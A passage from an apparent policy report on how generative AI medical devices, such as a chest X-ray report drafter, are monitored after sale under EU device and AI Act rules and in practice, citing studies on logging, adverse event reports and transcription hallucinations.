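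A literal reading of Rule 11 would put the chest X-ray tool in class III, because a missed pneumothorax can kill. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national authorities that writes guidance on the MDR, is less strict. Under its software guidance, revised in June 2025, the class depends on how much the information contributes to a decision and how ill the patient is. A manufacturer would probably argue that a draft only informs the radiologist, which points to class IIa. But a draft that names pneumonia contributes heavily to the diagnosis, which points to class IIb or higher for seriously ill patients. The manufacturer has to persuade a notified body to accept its classification. Notified bodies, usually private companies, certify devices of class IIa and above before sale and audit their makers afterward.

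Article 83 requires every manufacturer to actively collect and analyze data on its device for as long as the device is in use. Article 84 and Annex III require a written plan with a proactive process for collecting information, indicators with threshold values, and methods for investigating complaints. A manufacturer that only waited for radiologists to email complaints, which is mostly allowed in the US, would probably be in breach of EU law. It would need an indicator, such as the share of drafts in which the radiologist changed a finding, and a value at which it starts to investigate.

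Article 86 requires manufacturers to put the results in a periodic safety update report, along with sales volume and the size of the population using the device. They must update it at least yearly for classes IIb and III, and at least every two years for class IIa. Manufacturers of class I devices instead write a simpler report under Article 85. The notified body sees the periodic report and the national authority can ask for it, but the MDR gives hospitals no right to read it.

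The MDR does not specifically require manufacturers to collect radiologists' edits, and it does not oblige hospitals to hand them over. The MDCG published general guidance on post-market surveillance in December 2025, but it is not binding. In practice, the manufacturer decides in its plan what to collect, and the notified body can object if the plan seems inadequate. Privacy law is also less convenient than in the US. The General Data Protection Regulation allows the use of health data to keep medical devices safe but leaves the safeguards to other EU or national law, so a hospital group operating in two countries may face different rules in each.

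### Incidents and trends

Under Article 87 of the MDR, a manufacturer must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious public health threat. All three are shorter than the ordinary US limit of 30 days. The MDR does not require hospitals to report. It only tells member states to encourage them to, though some countries do require it.

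EU law defines a serious incident broadly, to include a malfunction or drop in performance that "might have led" to serious harm, directly or indirectly. Under the MDCG's guidance on incident terms, harm from a medical decision based on a device's information also counts. If a draft reads "no pneumothorax" and the radiologist catches the mistake, the manufacturer may have a reportable incident even though nobody was hurt. As in the US, the manufacturer would first have to learn of the correction, and it can dispute whether an error within the tool's known error rate is a malfunction.

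Article 88 requires a manufacturer to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may create unacceptable risks. The manufacturer chooses the expected rate, observation period and statistical method in advance, in its surveillance plan.

How well this works depends on how many mistakes reach the manufacturer. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 monthly drafts contain a minor mistake, such as a comparison with a scan that never took place. If *n* is the number of drafts, *p* the expected rate of mistakes and *r* the share of mistakes that someone reports, the monthly count *X* roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and a conventional 5% test raises an alarm at the smallest count *k* for which

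$$P(X \ge k) \le 0.05, \qquad X \sim \text{Poisson}(n\,p\,r)$$

If the manufacturer receives every edit, it expects 100 mistakes a month and the alarm goes off at 118. If the true rate doubled, it would see about 200, and the test would almost certainly detect the change within a month. If radiologists report only one mistake in 20, the manufacturer expects five reports a month and the alarm goes off at ten. If the true rate doubled, it would receive about ten reports, and the test would miss the change in 46% of months. The law is the same in both cases, and the detection rates differ only because of log access.

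### What the device rules allow an authority to inspect

After a serious incident, Article 89 requires the manufacturer to investigate. Until it has told the authority, the manufacturer must not alter the device in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. This is easy with a physical device such as a pump, which can be locked away. With a hosted model, the developer is not the manufacturer of the device, and may replace the version that produced the draft while the manufacturer is still completing its report.

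National device authorities have one power that reaches the developer. Article 93 lets them inspect the premises of a manufacturer's suppliers and subcontractors, without notice if necessary. Notified bodies can also visit suppliers during unannounced audits. These rules suit factories that make physical parts. An inspector at a model developer's office could ask about version control, but the MDR has no provision on token probabilities or hidden states, and the servers may be outside the EU.

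### Which parts of the AI Act apply in December 2026

Under the AI Act, the company responsible for an AI system is its provider, and an organization that uses the system professionally is a deployer. In the running example, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital group is the deployer. A medical device that is an AI system, or has one as a safety component, counts as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. The X-ray tool would therefore be high-risk if it falls in class IIa or above.

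In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, the rules now apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than before. According to the law firm Steptoe's alert *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the new law took effect on July 27, 2026 and did not postpone the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025.

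Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A, but only a few of its articles apply to products in Section B. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A. According to MedTech Europe, a trade association, Parliament had wanted to fold the AI requirements into the device rules, but the Council, which represents national governments, secured parallel duties under both laws.

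Articles 72 to 74, on monitoring, incidents and authorities' access, are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. They have formally applied since August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a medical device high-risk does not apply until 2028. These articles therefore probably have no effect on medical devices before then.

Many devices may remain exempt from the rules even after that date. Under the Omnibus, a system first sold before August 2, 2028 is covered only if its design changes significantly afterward, and further copies of the same type and model are also exempt. A manufacturer that launches a tool in June 2028 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years. Replacing the tool's foundation model would probably count as a significant change. An unannounced update by the model's developer is harder to classify, because the manufacturer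 has changed nothing and may not know about the update. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which could affect state-run hospitals if they count as public authorities.

The Commission must also adopt acts by August 2027 that specify where device law already provides equal or better protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 need not apply. These articles include the logging duties and the supplier agreement. The MDR has no real equivalent of either, so the Commission has little basis for dropping them.

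### Logs

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically over its lifetime. The records must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after sale. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, so the manufacturer of a medical device decides what counts as an event. It could store every prompt, retrieved document, draft and version label, or little more than times and error codes. Storing so little would be hard to defend, because people can't trace a substantial modification in a log that omits the model version. The article doesn't mention token probabilities, so a manufacturer could comply without recording them.

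Article 19 requires the manufacturer, and Article 26 the hospital, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for some of the errors that matter most. If a draft omits a small lung nodule in January, the cancer may not appear on a scan until the following year. By then the manufacturer may have deleted the prompt and the original draft, though the hospital would still have the signed report. The model developer has no logging duty under these articles because it is neither the tool's provider nor its deployer.

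Other articles determine who can read the logs. Article 13 requires the manufacturer's instructions to explain, where relevant, how the hospital can collect and interpret them. Article 21 lets an authority request logs under the manufacturer's control. Neither article gives the hospital a right to the manufacturer's own logs, so a hospital that wants the assembled prompts still has to negotiate for them.

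Under Article 26, the hospital must also monitor the tool as the instructions direct and immediately inform the manufacturer of a serious incident. This may be the most useful change for device monitoring, because it turns what the MDR only encourages into an EU-wide duty.

The Omnibus also lets hospitals use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias in high-risk systems when other data would not be enough. A hospital could check, for example, whether drafts miss more findings in one ethnic group. One condition is that no other party receives or accesses the data, so the hospital could not rely on the same permission to send the patient-level records to the manufacturer.

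### The written agreement with the model developer

Article 25(4) of the AI Act comes closest to giving manufacturers a right of technical access. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies part of it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2024 version covered suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The Omnibus added AI models by name, so the supplier of a model behind an API is covered whether or not the model counts as a component.

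It also made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). This improves on the American position, where a developer can decline to sign a manufacturer's supplier agreement without consequence. The fines apply to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of a provider includes companies that develop general-purpose models. A company that supplies only a specialized radiology model might argue that it is neither a provider nor an operator.

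How much access the agreement must grant depends on how "necessary" is interpreted. The manufacturer might want to flag drafts in which the model gave a low probability to a word such as "no". It would argue that it needs token probabilities because the AI Act requires it to maintain accuracy and monitor performance, and its monitoring plan relies on them to do this. The developer could reply that the manufacturer can comply with a different plan, for instance by paying clinicians to review more drafts. Both arguments are reasonable, but the manufacturer's is stronger if technical evidence shows that token probabilities find errors that a review of the text would miss.

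A claim to hidden states is weaker, because the agreement has to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art" and a developer could argue that no accepted standard for monitoring medical devices uses them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its staff updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. The Commission is due to write guidelines on Article 25, which could settle what "technical access" includes.

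Article 25(2) is more specific but easier to avoid. It applies when one company turns another's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by giving a general assistant a medical purpose. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and "targeted technical access" for testing and validation. The provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in its terms of use could be enough to do that.

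### What model developers already owe

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep two sets of documents up to date. The fuller set covers training, testing and evaluation results, and goes on request to the EU's AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or to national authorities. The other set is for companies that build the model into their own systems. It must help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and comply with the Act, while allowing the developer to protect trade secrets.

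A manufacturer can therefore obtain some documentation today, whereas the FDA's proposed master file would be voluntary and might never reach the manufacturer. But Annex XII requires only modest contents, such as the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. A developer could satisfy the training data item by stating that it used public web data and licensed medical images. The manufacturer would still not know how many of the images showed children, or how the model scored on them.

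Because the developer must keep its documents current, the manufacturer can also use them as a partial change log, comparing this month's documents with last year's to see whether the developer reports a new version. Developers that sign the transparency chapter of the Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) make this easier by promising to answer requests for the documents within 14 days in normal circumstances and to keep old versions for ten years. But Article 53 does not require a developer to warn its customers before a change, and a small change, such as a stricter filter that blocks images of injured children, may never appear in the documents.

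Some models fall outside Article 53. A foundation model that can only write radiology reports may be too narrow to count as general-purpose, and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents unless they count as a systemic risk under the Act. An open-weight model gives the manufacturer white-box access anyway. A manufacturer that rents a narrow, closed model is worst off, because it must wait for Article 25(4) to apply in 2028.

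### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

Article 72 requires the manufacturer to collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's life, including, where relevant, data on how the system interacts with other AI systems. Manufacturers may include this monitoring in their existing MDR plans. The data "may be provided by deployers", so the article does not by itself entitle the manufacturer to the hospital's edits or outcomes. The Commission was going to impose a common template for monitoring plans, but under the Omnibus it will publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. This gives manufacturers flexibility but makes their results harder to compare.

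Article 73 of the AI Act adds little to incident reporting for medical devices. Manufacturers still report injuries under the MDR, and they report under the AI Act only when an incident breaches EU law protecting fundamental rights. If the X-ray tool systematically missed more disease in one ethnic group, that might qualify as discrimination. To judge such a case, an authority would need results for each group rather than a single draft, and therefore logs that can be linked to patients' characteristics.

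### What authorities can open

Article 74 gives national authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, where their work requires it. They can also see source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have already exhausted tests based on the data and documents. Source code is of limited use because the code that runs a language model is fairly short and generic, and what the model has learned is in its weights.

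Notified bodies have the clearer legal basis for access to the weights. Under Annex VII, a notified body may examine the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", once other reasonable means of verifying compliance have failed. This provision also applies to medical devices. The Omnibus extended the list of Annex VII provisions that apply to them by adding the section on periodic audits after certification, in which the notified body may run extra tests.

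Both powers are weak because the access comes from the provider, and a manufacturer that rents its model has no weights to hand over. It would first have to obtain them, or permission for an inspection on the developer's premises, through its Article 25(4) agreement.

Article 75(3) gives authorities a way to get information without relying on the manufacturer. If an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the general-purpose model inside, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access to that information. The AI Office must then supply what it considers relevant within 30 days, but this may not include the model itself.

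Under Article 92, the AI Office can itself evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That phrase is broad enough to cover hidden states. But the AI Office may use this power only to investigate systemic risks across the EU or, when documents have proved insufficient, to check whether the developer meets its own duties. A rise in missed pneumothoraces at one hospital group would not meet either condition.

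The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over some finished systems, including the power to order a company to provide access and retain data. These powers cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, except those related to products regulated under Annex I. The AI Office could therefore use them on a developer's own general chatbot that patients consult about symptoms, but not on the X-ray tool.

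### What each monitor could demand from the developer

The table shows how these rules apply to a rented general-purpose model inside the X-ray tool, assuming the tool is high-risk and the adopted law does not change.

| Who asks | Token probabilities | Hidden states | Change log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Now: only under its API contract. From August 2028: Article 25(4), if its compliance depends on them | Same basis from 2028, but a much weaker claim | Now: current documents under Article 53. From 2028: advance notice, if the Article 25(4) agreement includes it |
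| Hospital | No right | No right | No right |
| National authority | From 2028: the manufacturer's logs, if they contain them; otherwise Article 75(3) | From 2028: possibly Article 75(3) | Now: the developer's technical documentation under Article 53 |
| Notified body | From 2028: through the manufacturer | From 2028: the trained model as a last resort, through the manufacturer | Through the manufacturer |
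| AI Office | Now: Article 92, for its own purposes | Now: Article 92, for its own purposes | Now: Article 53 |
| Independent evaluator | Only if an authority appoints it | Only if an authority appoints it | Only if an authority appoints it |

Suppose radiologists begin correcting far more drafts than usual in December 2026, and the manufacturer suspects that the model has changed. The manufacturer can ask the developer for current documentation and, if the developer ignores the request, complain to the AI Office under Article 89 of the AI Act. It can demand the probabilities behind last week's drafts only if its contract provides for them. In 2029 it could also invoke its Article 25(4) agreement, and a national authority investigating the tool could ask the AI Office for help.

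Even then, the original hidden states would probably be gone. Someone with the exact weights and a complete log can closely reproduce them by rerunning the same input and draft through the model. But neither law requires a developer to keep the weights of a retired version for a device investigation, so the manufacturer would have to ask for that in its contract.

### The proposal to change the device rules

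The Omnibus left the argument about medical devices unresolved. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 16, 2025) would revise the MDR and the parallel regulation on laboratory tests, and move both from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's annex. The high-risk requirements would apply to devices in Section B only if a further Commission act made them apply, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, adds that the Commission would have to take those requirements into account when writing such acts.

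None of this is law. Lawmakers declined to move devices in the Omnibus, but the device proposal is a separate bill, and MedTech Europe calls it critical to resolving concerns that the Omnibus left open. In June 2026 the Council still needed more work before it could agree a position, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*. Parliament's health committee voted on December 3. That day TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing and certification bodies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the committee kept some form of exemption. The association's members sell independent testing, so they also have a commercial interest in the outcome. In July, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reported that final negotiations between Parliament and the Council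 could begin around the end of the year.

If medical devices move to Section B, Articles 53 and 92 would still apply, because they govern models rather than devices. The AI Act's duties on logs, supplier agreements and monitoring would stop applying directly to medical devices, and the Commission would decide which of them to restore. The German Medical Association (2026) opposes the move. If it goes ahead, the Association wants lawmakers to write the Act's technical requirements and the duties of deployers into the MDR. That would keep the logging requirement in Article 12 and the hospital's duties in Article 26, but not the duty on supplier agreements in Article 25.

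When the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, lawmakers ordered the Commission to carry over the technical requirements and the articles on quality management, log retention, monitoring and incident reports. They left out Article 25. If they treat medical devices the same way, a manufacturer will still have to monitor the tool but will lose its statutory claim to the developer's cooperation.

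## How are medical AI systems monitored in practice?

Manufacturers publish little about how they monitor AI devices, so the public evidence comes mainly from device summaries, adverse event reports and a few hospital projects. Most of it concerns classifiers and other predictive models, although hospitals already use many generative tools. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) cites a May 2025 count of at least 377 US health systems and providers that had piloted or adopted 70 such tools from 49 companies.

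### What manufacturers disclose

The preprint *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) reviews the public summaries of 692 AI devices that FDA authorized between 1995 and 2023. The researchers found a prospective study for post-market surveillance, meaning one that collects new data after it begins, in 62 of them (9.0%). A broader claim circulates widely, that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health-care tools have a surveillance plan for use after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this claim and cites the review as its source.

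A manufacturer can have a surveillance plan without running such a study and has little reason to describe the plan in a public summary, so the share with some kind of plan is unknown. It is probably well above 9%, since US quality rules require manufacturers to handle complaints and gather feedback. The preprint is also careless in places, giving the share of devices with data on race or ethnicity as 3.6% in the results and 14.5% in the discussion.

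More recent summaries disclose about as little. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 and analyzed 519, excluding the other 586 for lacking relevant evidence. Only 43 of the 519 (8.3%) contained evidence of traceability, a category that included logging, continuous evaluation and records of where data and models came from. Counting the excluded summaries, the share may be closer to 4%. Even the 43 mostly referred to technical records, version control or audit documents. A hospital comparing two products usually can't tell from these summaries which manufacturer would notice a decline in performance.

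Dolin and colleagues describe current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive. Clinicians occasionally check average performance, and by the time they notice a decline, patients may already have been harmed. An average can also hide a decline in one group of patients. This is a position paper rather than a survey of hospitals. It proposes a set of formal statistical tests as a remedy, but explicitly excludes generative models from their scope.

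*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written by a mostly Google team, describes how monitoring of generative tools is divided. The developer tracks drift and system stability, while the adopting organization checks safety in the clinical workflow. The team thinks complaints and other reactive signals are unlikely to be enough, and warns that data silos may limit monitoring across organizations. In the chest X-ray example, different organizations would hold the prompts and the outcomes, so nobody could calculate how often a given prompt led to a missed diagnosis.

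### What the FDA's adverse event reports contain

FDA stores adverse event reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in a dataset of 823 AI devices. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports (63%): a laboratory system that identifies microorganisms and a home blood glucose monitor. (The paper's text attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but its own table doesn't support that.)

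Babic and colleagues point out that manufacturers with many reports may simply be more diligent about reporting, so a high count doesn't show that a device is dangerous. MAUDE also doesn't record how often a device is used, so nobody can turn the counts into rates. None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and 32% had no date. Two reports were classified as deaths, but in one the family said the device was not involved, and in the other nothing indicated that it was.

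Most AI devices have no adverse event reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found reports for 36 of 691 devices (5.2%), and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found them for 52 of 903 (5.8%). The recall data suggest that a lack of reports doesn't show that a device is safe. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices in the second study, and 22 of these had no matching report in MAUDE or safety notice from 18 European regulators, the sources that outsiders would check. The researchers matched records by product and company name, so they may have missed some.

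Recalls also give a better idea of what goes wrong. Lin and colleagues counted 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributed 85 of the recalls to software. One product could bring up a different patient's scan when a clinician compared scans. The same fault in a report-drafting tool would produce a fluent comparison with another patient's X-ray.

Reports seldom isolate the AI component. *AI Integration in Hospitals Brings Risks of Surgical Errors and Misidentified Organs* cites a Reuters tally of at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 involving products on FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them mentioned a problem with software, an algorithm or programming. Some of the others may have nothing to do with AI, because a listed product can also have a faulty cable or battery. A report that omits the software version may also describe software that no hospital still runs. Sebin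 and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorized radiology AI devices had received a version update.

### Why a wrong paragraph seldom becomes a report

Suppose a draft in the running example describes a healed rib fracture that the patient never had. A clinician can delete the sentence in two seconds, but the deletion generally doesn't count as a complaint, so the manufacturer may never learn of the error. US clinicians also have no personal duty to report, as *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* notes.

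The legal term "malfunction" is also a poor fit for errors that are visible only across many cases. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. That isn't necessarily a malfunction, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is clearly miscalibrated, but no single case would reveal this. Likewise, one missed nodule in a drafted report proves little, because radiologists miss small nodules too. A rise from 20 omissions a month to 60 would matter a great deal, but people file adverse event reports about individual events, not rates.

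If the radiologist overlooks the mistake, it becomes part of a signed report, and anyone who reviews the case later will take it for the radiologist's error unless the hospital or manufacturer kept the original draft. A human error can also be mistaken for a software error. In a case that Babic and colleagues describe, a company reported an injury after its heart scan analysis missed a problem, then concluded that a human analyst had made the mistake.

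### MedLog, a record of every use

Noori and colleagues propose to fill this gap with MedLog, a standard format for recording each use of a medical AI model. They modeled it on syslog, which computer systems have long used to record events. Each time a model runs, the software creates a record with nine fields.

| Field | What it holds | In the chest X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time, server, event identifier | When the request ran |
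| Model instance | Model, version, links to documentation | The foundation model's version |
| User | The person or process that called the model | The manufacturer's software, and the radiologist if known |
| Target | Whom or what the output is about | The patient |
| Inputs | Data and prompts, or identifiers for retrieving them | The image and the assembled prompt |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Retrieved documents, reasoning traces, confidence scores | The earlier report that the software retrieved |
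| Outputs | What the user saw | The original draft |
| Outcomes | Later actions and results | A CT scan three months later |
| Feedback | Ratings and comments | The radiologist's complaint about a sentence |

The software builds the record in stages, writing the first part when the request starts so that a record exists even if the model fails. In the case of the empty draft for an injured child, a reviewer could at least confirm from the log that a request went out and nothing useful came back. Someone can add the outcome months later. To limit storage and protect privacy, a hospital can keep pointers to clinical data instead of copies and save detailed traces only for a sample of cases or after a major update.

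A hospital can install MedLog without its vendors' cooperation by placing it where requests leave the hospital's network. MedLog will then record only what passes that point. In the running example, it would record the image going out and the draft coming back, but not the assembled prompt, the model version or any token probabilities. MedLog can store the missing information, but it doesn't give the hospital a right to obtain it from the vendor.

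The largest of four pilots took place at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York and produced 2,914,264 records covering 791,319 patients between May and December 2025. The model, made by the health records company Epic, predicts whether a patient will miss an appointment, so it is neither generative nor diagnostic. Its AUC was 0.646, meaning it had a 64.6% chance of giving a randomly chosen missed appointment a higher risk score than a randomly chosen kept one, compared with 50% for guessing.

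The log revealed where the model did worse than its average:

- **Evening appointments:** patients missed 58.5% of them, but the model predicted 31.7%. There were only 2,122 such records, or 0.07% of the total, and 42.2% were for women's health, compared with 5.9% at other times.
- **Changed appointments:** after staff modified a booking, the model overestimated the risk of a missed visit by 9.6 percentage points.
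- **Severe weather:** missed visits rose by an average of 5.46 percentage points during events such as heat waves and flash floods, and the AUC fell by as much as 0.084.

An occasional check of the overall average would probably have missed the evening problem. But this model was unusually easy to monitor because the scheduling system recorded whether each patient came. Drafted X-ray reports have no equivalent record, so finding which of 2.9 million logged drafts were wrong would still require radiologists or follow-up scans.

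A smaller pilot in Bern found a more dangerous failure. The hospital's intensive care unit uses a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, partly from laboratory results. Noori and colleagues compared the model's risk scores for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours by the age of their latest blood test. The average score was 0.18 when that test was under 2 hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Clinicians could therefore be reassured by a score that had fallen only because nobody had tested the patient recently. The model's developers had anticipated such an effect but measured only a small one before deployment, in an analysis that excluded time points with missing measurements. The pilot found the problem from inputs, outputs and outcomes, without access to the model's internals.

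### Two generative tools in use

Published accounts of hospitals monitoring generative tools are still rare. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review that found 4,609 studies of clinical language models. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data, and only 19 of those were prospective randomized trials. Two accounts of tools in use are informative, though neither describes a long-running monitoring program.

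The first comes from the University of California San Diego's health system, where a language model reads patients' charts to help report on the quality of sepsis care. The official measure takes 63 steps, and staff traditionally review the charts by hand. In a three-month MedLog pilot, the hospital logged all 3,766 calls to the model, across 17 questions. The system asks the model each question several times and takes a majority vote, so Noori and colleagues could measure how often the answers agreed.

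Agreement averaged 95.4%. It was 100% for pregnancy status, which the chart normally states, and 86.4% for whether the patient had an infection, which requires interpretation. The model also had trouble determining whether a note meant the patient had already left the hospital or only moved within it. It gave contradictory answers for 36.6% of the patients for whom it was asked this question. The researchers saw no sign of data shift over the three months.

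The hospital can use these figures to decide which questions need human review, but the figures measure consistency rather than accuracy. A model that misread a chart the same way five times would score 100%. To catch that kind of mistake, the hospital would need to log a correct answer for each question, probably from a person.

In an evaluation at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, reviewers examined 1,469 encounters in which a language model advised clinicians and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final documentation, so the clinicians kept out the other 48, or about 42%. In 118 encounters (8.0%), the tool fully mitigated a risk that was already present. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and the investigators attributed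 no serious adverse events to the tool.

The Kenyan reviewers had both the model's advice and the final notes, so they could estimate how many harmful recommendations the clinicians caught. With only the notes, they would have found at most 67 of these recommendations and might have blamed the clinicians for them. If they had seen only the advice, they would have overstated how much of it reached patients' records. Because the review was retrospective, it couldn't have alerted the clinics if the rate of harmful recommendations had doubled the following month.

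### Monitoring capabilities instead of products

A hospital may review too few errors from any one generative product to notice a pattern. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring by capability, such as summarizing or translating, across all the tools that use the same model. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to summarize hospital stays, write up consultations and prepare discharge instructions. Each tool occasionally omits information, but too rarely to reveal a trend. When the hospital pools the omissions from all three tools, it finds that they occur when the input exceeds a certain length, so it shortens the inputs for all three.

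Monitoring several tools together can have a large statistical benefit. Suppose, as in the earlier example of clinician review, that reviewers check 200 outputs a month from each of three tools, and that the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. For a single tool, the chance of finding no more than the usual two errors is 24%. If the rate doubles in all three tools, the chance of finding no more than the usual six errors among 600 outputs is only about 4%. But if it doubles in just one tool, that chance is about 31%, so the combined count is more likely to miss the change than a count for that tool alone. A hospital therefore needs to track both the combined count and each tool's own count, and Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still require their own monitoring.

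They also argue that drift methods designed for classifiers suit language models poorly. A sepsis classifier learns from labeled cases in a particular population, and its accuracy tends to fall as patients and medical practice change. A monitor can therefore compare new inputs with the training data and treat a growing difference as a warning. A general language model has no comparable baseline, because it wasn't trained specifically on a given hospital's discharge summaries and its training data are enormous and often unknown. Its performance changes for other reasons, such as a reworded prompt, outdated medical knowledge or an update by the developer.

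This argument is convincing for general models but weaker for the chest X-ray tool. If its manufacturer fine-tuned the model on X-rays and reports from a few hospitals, the tool has a bounded training population, and images from new portable machines could still cause errors. Kellogg and colleagues themselves expect language models to behave differently across populations in unpredictable ways. Monitoring inputs for changes is still useful, though a hospital may have to compare them with its own earlier inputs instead of the training data.

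Capability-based monitoring is still a proposal, with no results from a deployment. Under the proposal, hospitals would need to work out which capabilities to track, how often to test them and what error rate should raise an alarm. The suggested method is for a second language model to screen outputs frequently and for people to review the ones it flags. A hospital would also need to know which of its products share a model. If it buys tools from three manufacturers and none names the foundation model, it can't group the tools correctly.

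### Whisper and the deleted recordings

In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, and published its weights. Companies used it to build medical scribes, which record a consultation, transcribe it and draft the clinical note. Whisper sometimes invented text, particularly during pauses. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested it in 2023 on just over 13,000 short recordings and found invented phrases or sentences in 187 of them, or about 1.4%. They judged 38% of the inventions harmful, for example because the invented text added violence or false claims about a person.

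That rate comes from a research collection of recordings of people with and without aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke), not from medical visits. It is also out of date, because most of the problem recordings no longer produced invented text when the researchers retested them in December 2023.

In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that Nabla's scribe, which is based on Whisper, had transcribed an estimated 7 million medical visits. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using it. Nabla said it knew that Whisper could hallucinate and was addressing the problem. It also told the AP that its tool erased the original audio for data safety.

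Access to Whisper's internals could not have made up for the missing audio. Anyone who runs Whisper on their own servers has white-box access, and the standard software returns an average log-probability for each segment and an estimate of whether it contained speech. A manufacturer could use these numbers to flag suspicious passages, but someone has to listen to the recording to find out whether a flagged passage was invented. Once the recording is gone, a reviewer can compare the note with the transcript, but both will contain the invention. The only remaining check is the clinician's memory. A clinician would probably notice "hyperactivated antibiotics", a treatment Whisper invented in one of the AP's examples, but could easily overlook an invented "no known allergies".

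Nabla had an understandable reason to delete the audio, since recordings of consultations are extremely sensitive and a breach could expose thousands of patients. But a clinic could instead keep a small sample for a limited time. With patients' consent, a clinic with 10,000 visits a month could keep a random 2% of recordings for 30 days, which would give reviewers 200 visits to check against the audio.

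The technology has changed since the AP's report. In March 2025, OpenAI introduced newer transcription models that it said made fewer errors than Whisper, and its API can return token probabilities for them. Some scribes, including one from the company Abridge, also let a clinician select a sentence in the note and hear the audio it came from. Hospitals shouldn't assume that the 2023 error rate or Nabla's 2024 deletion policy applies to a scribe they buy in December 2026. They should ask the vendor how long it keeps the audio and whether the hospital's reviewers can listen to it.

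## How much can a monitor detect from inputs and outputs alone?

A mistake in a draft report can reach a patient only through the text, as a wrong or missing statement. A monitor that has the image, the draft and a competent radiologist therefore has what it needs to find the mistake without token probabilities, hidden states or the model developer's cooperation, and the method keeps working if the developer replaces the model. The obstacle is the radiologist's time, so the case for black-box monitoring depends on how many drafts people must read and how far software can reduce that number.

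### How many drafts clinicians have to read

In the simplest design, clinicians review a random sample of drafts each month and count the errors. The count can be used in the kind of hypothesis test that Dolin and colleagues propose for predictive models. The test assumes that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance chosen in advance, and the monitor raises an alarm only if the sample provides strong evidence against that assumption.

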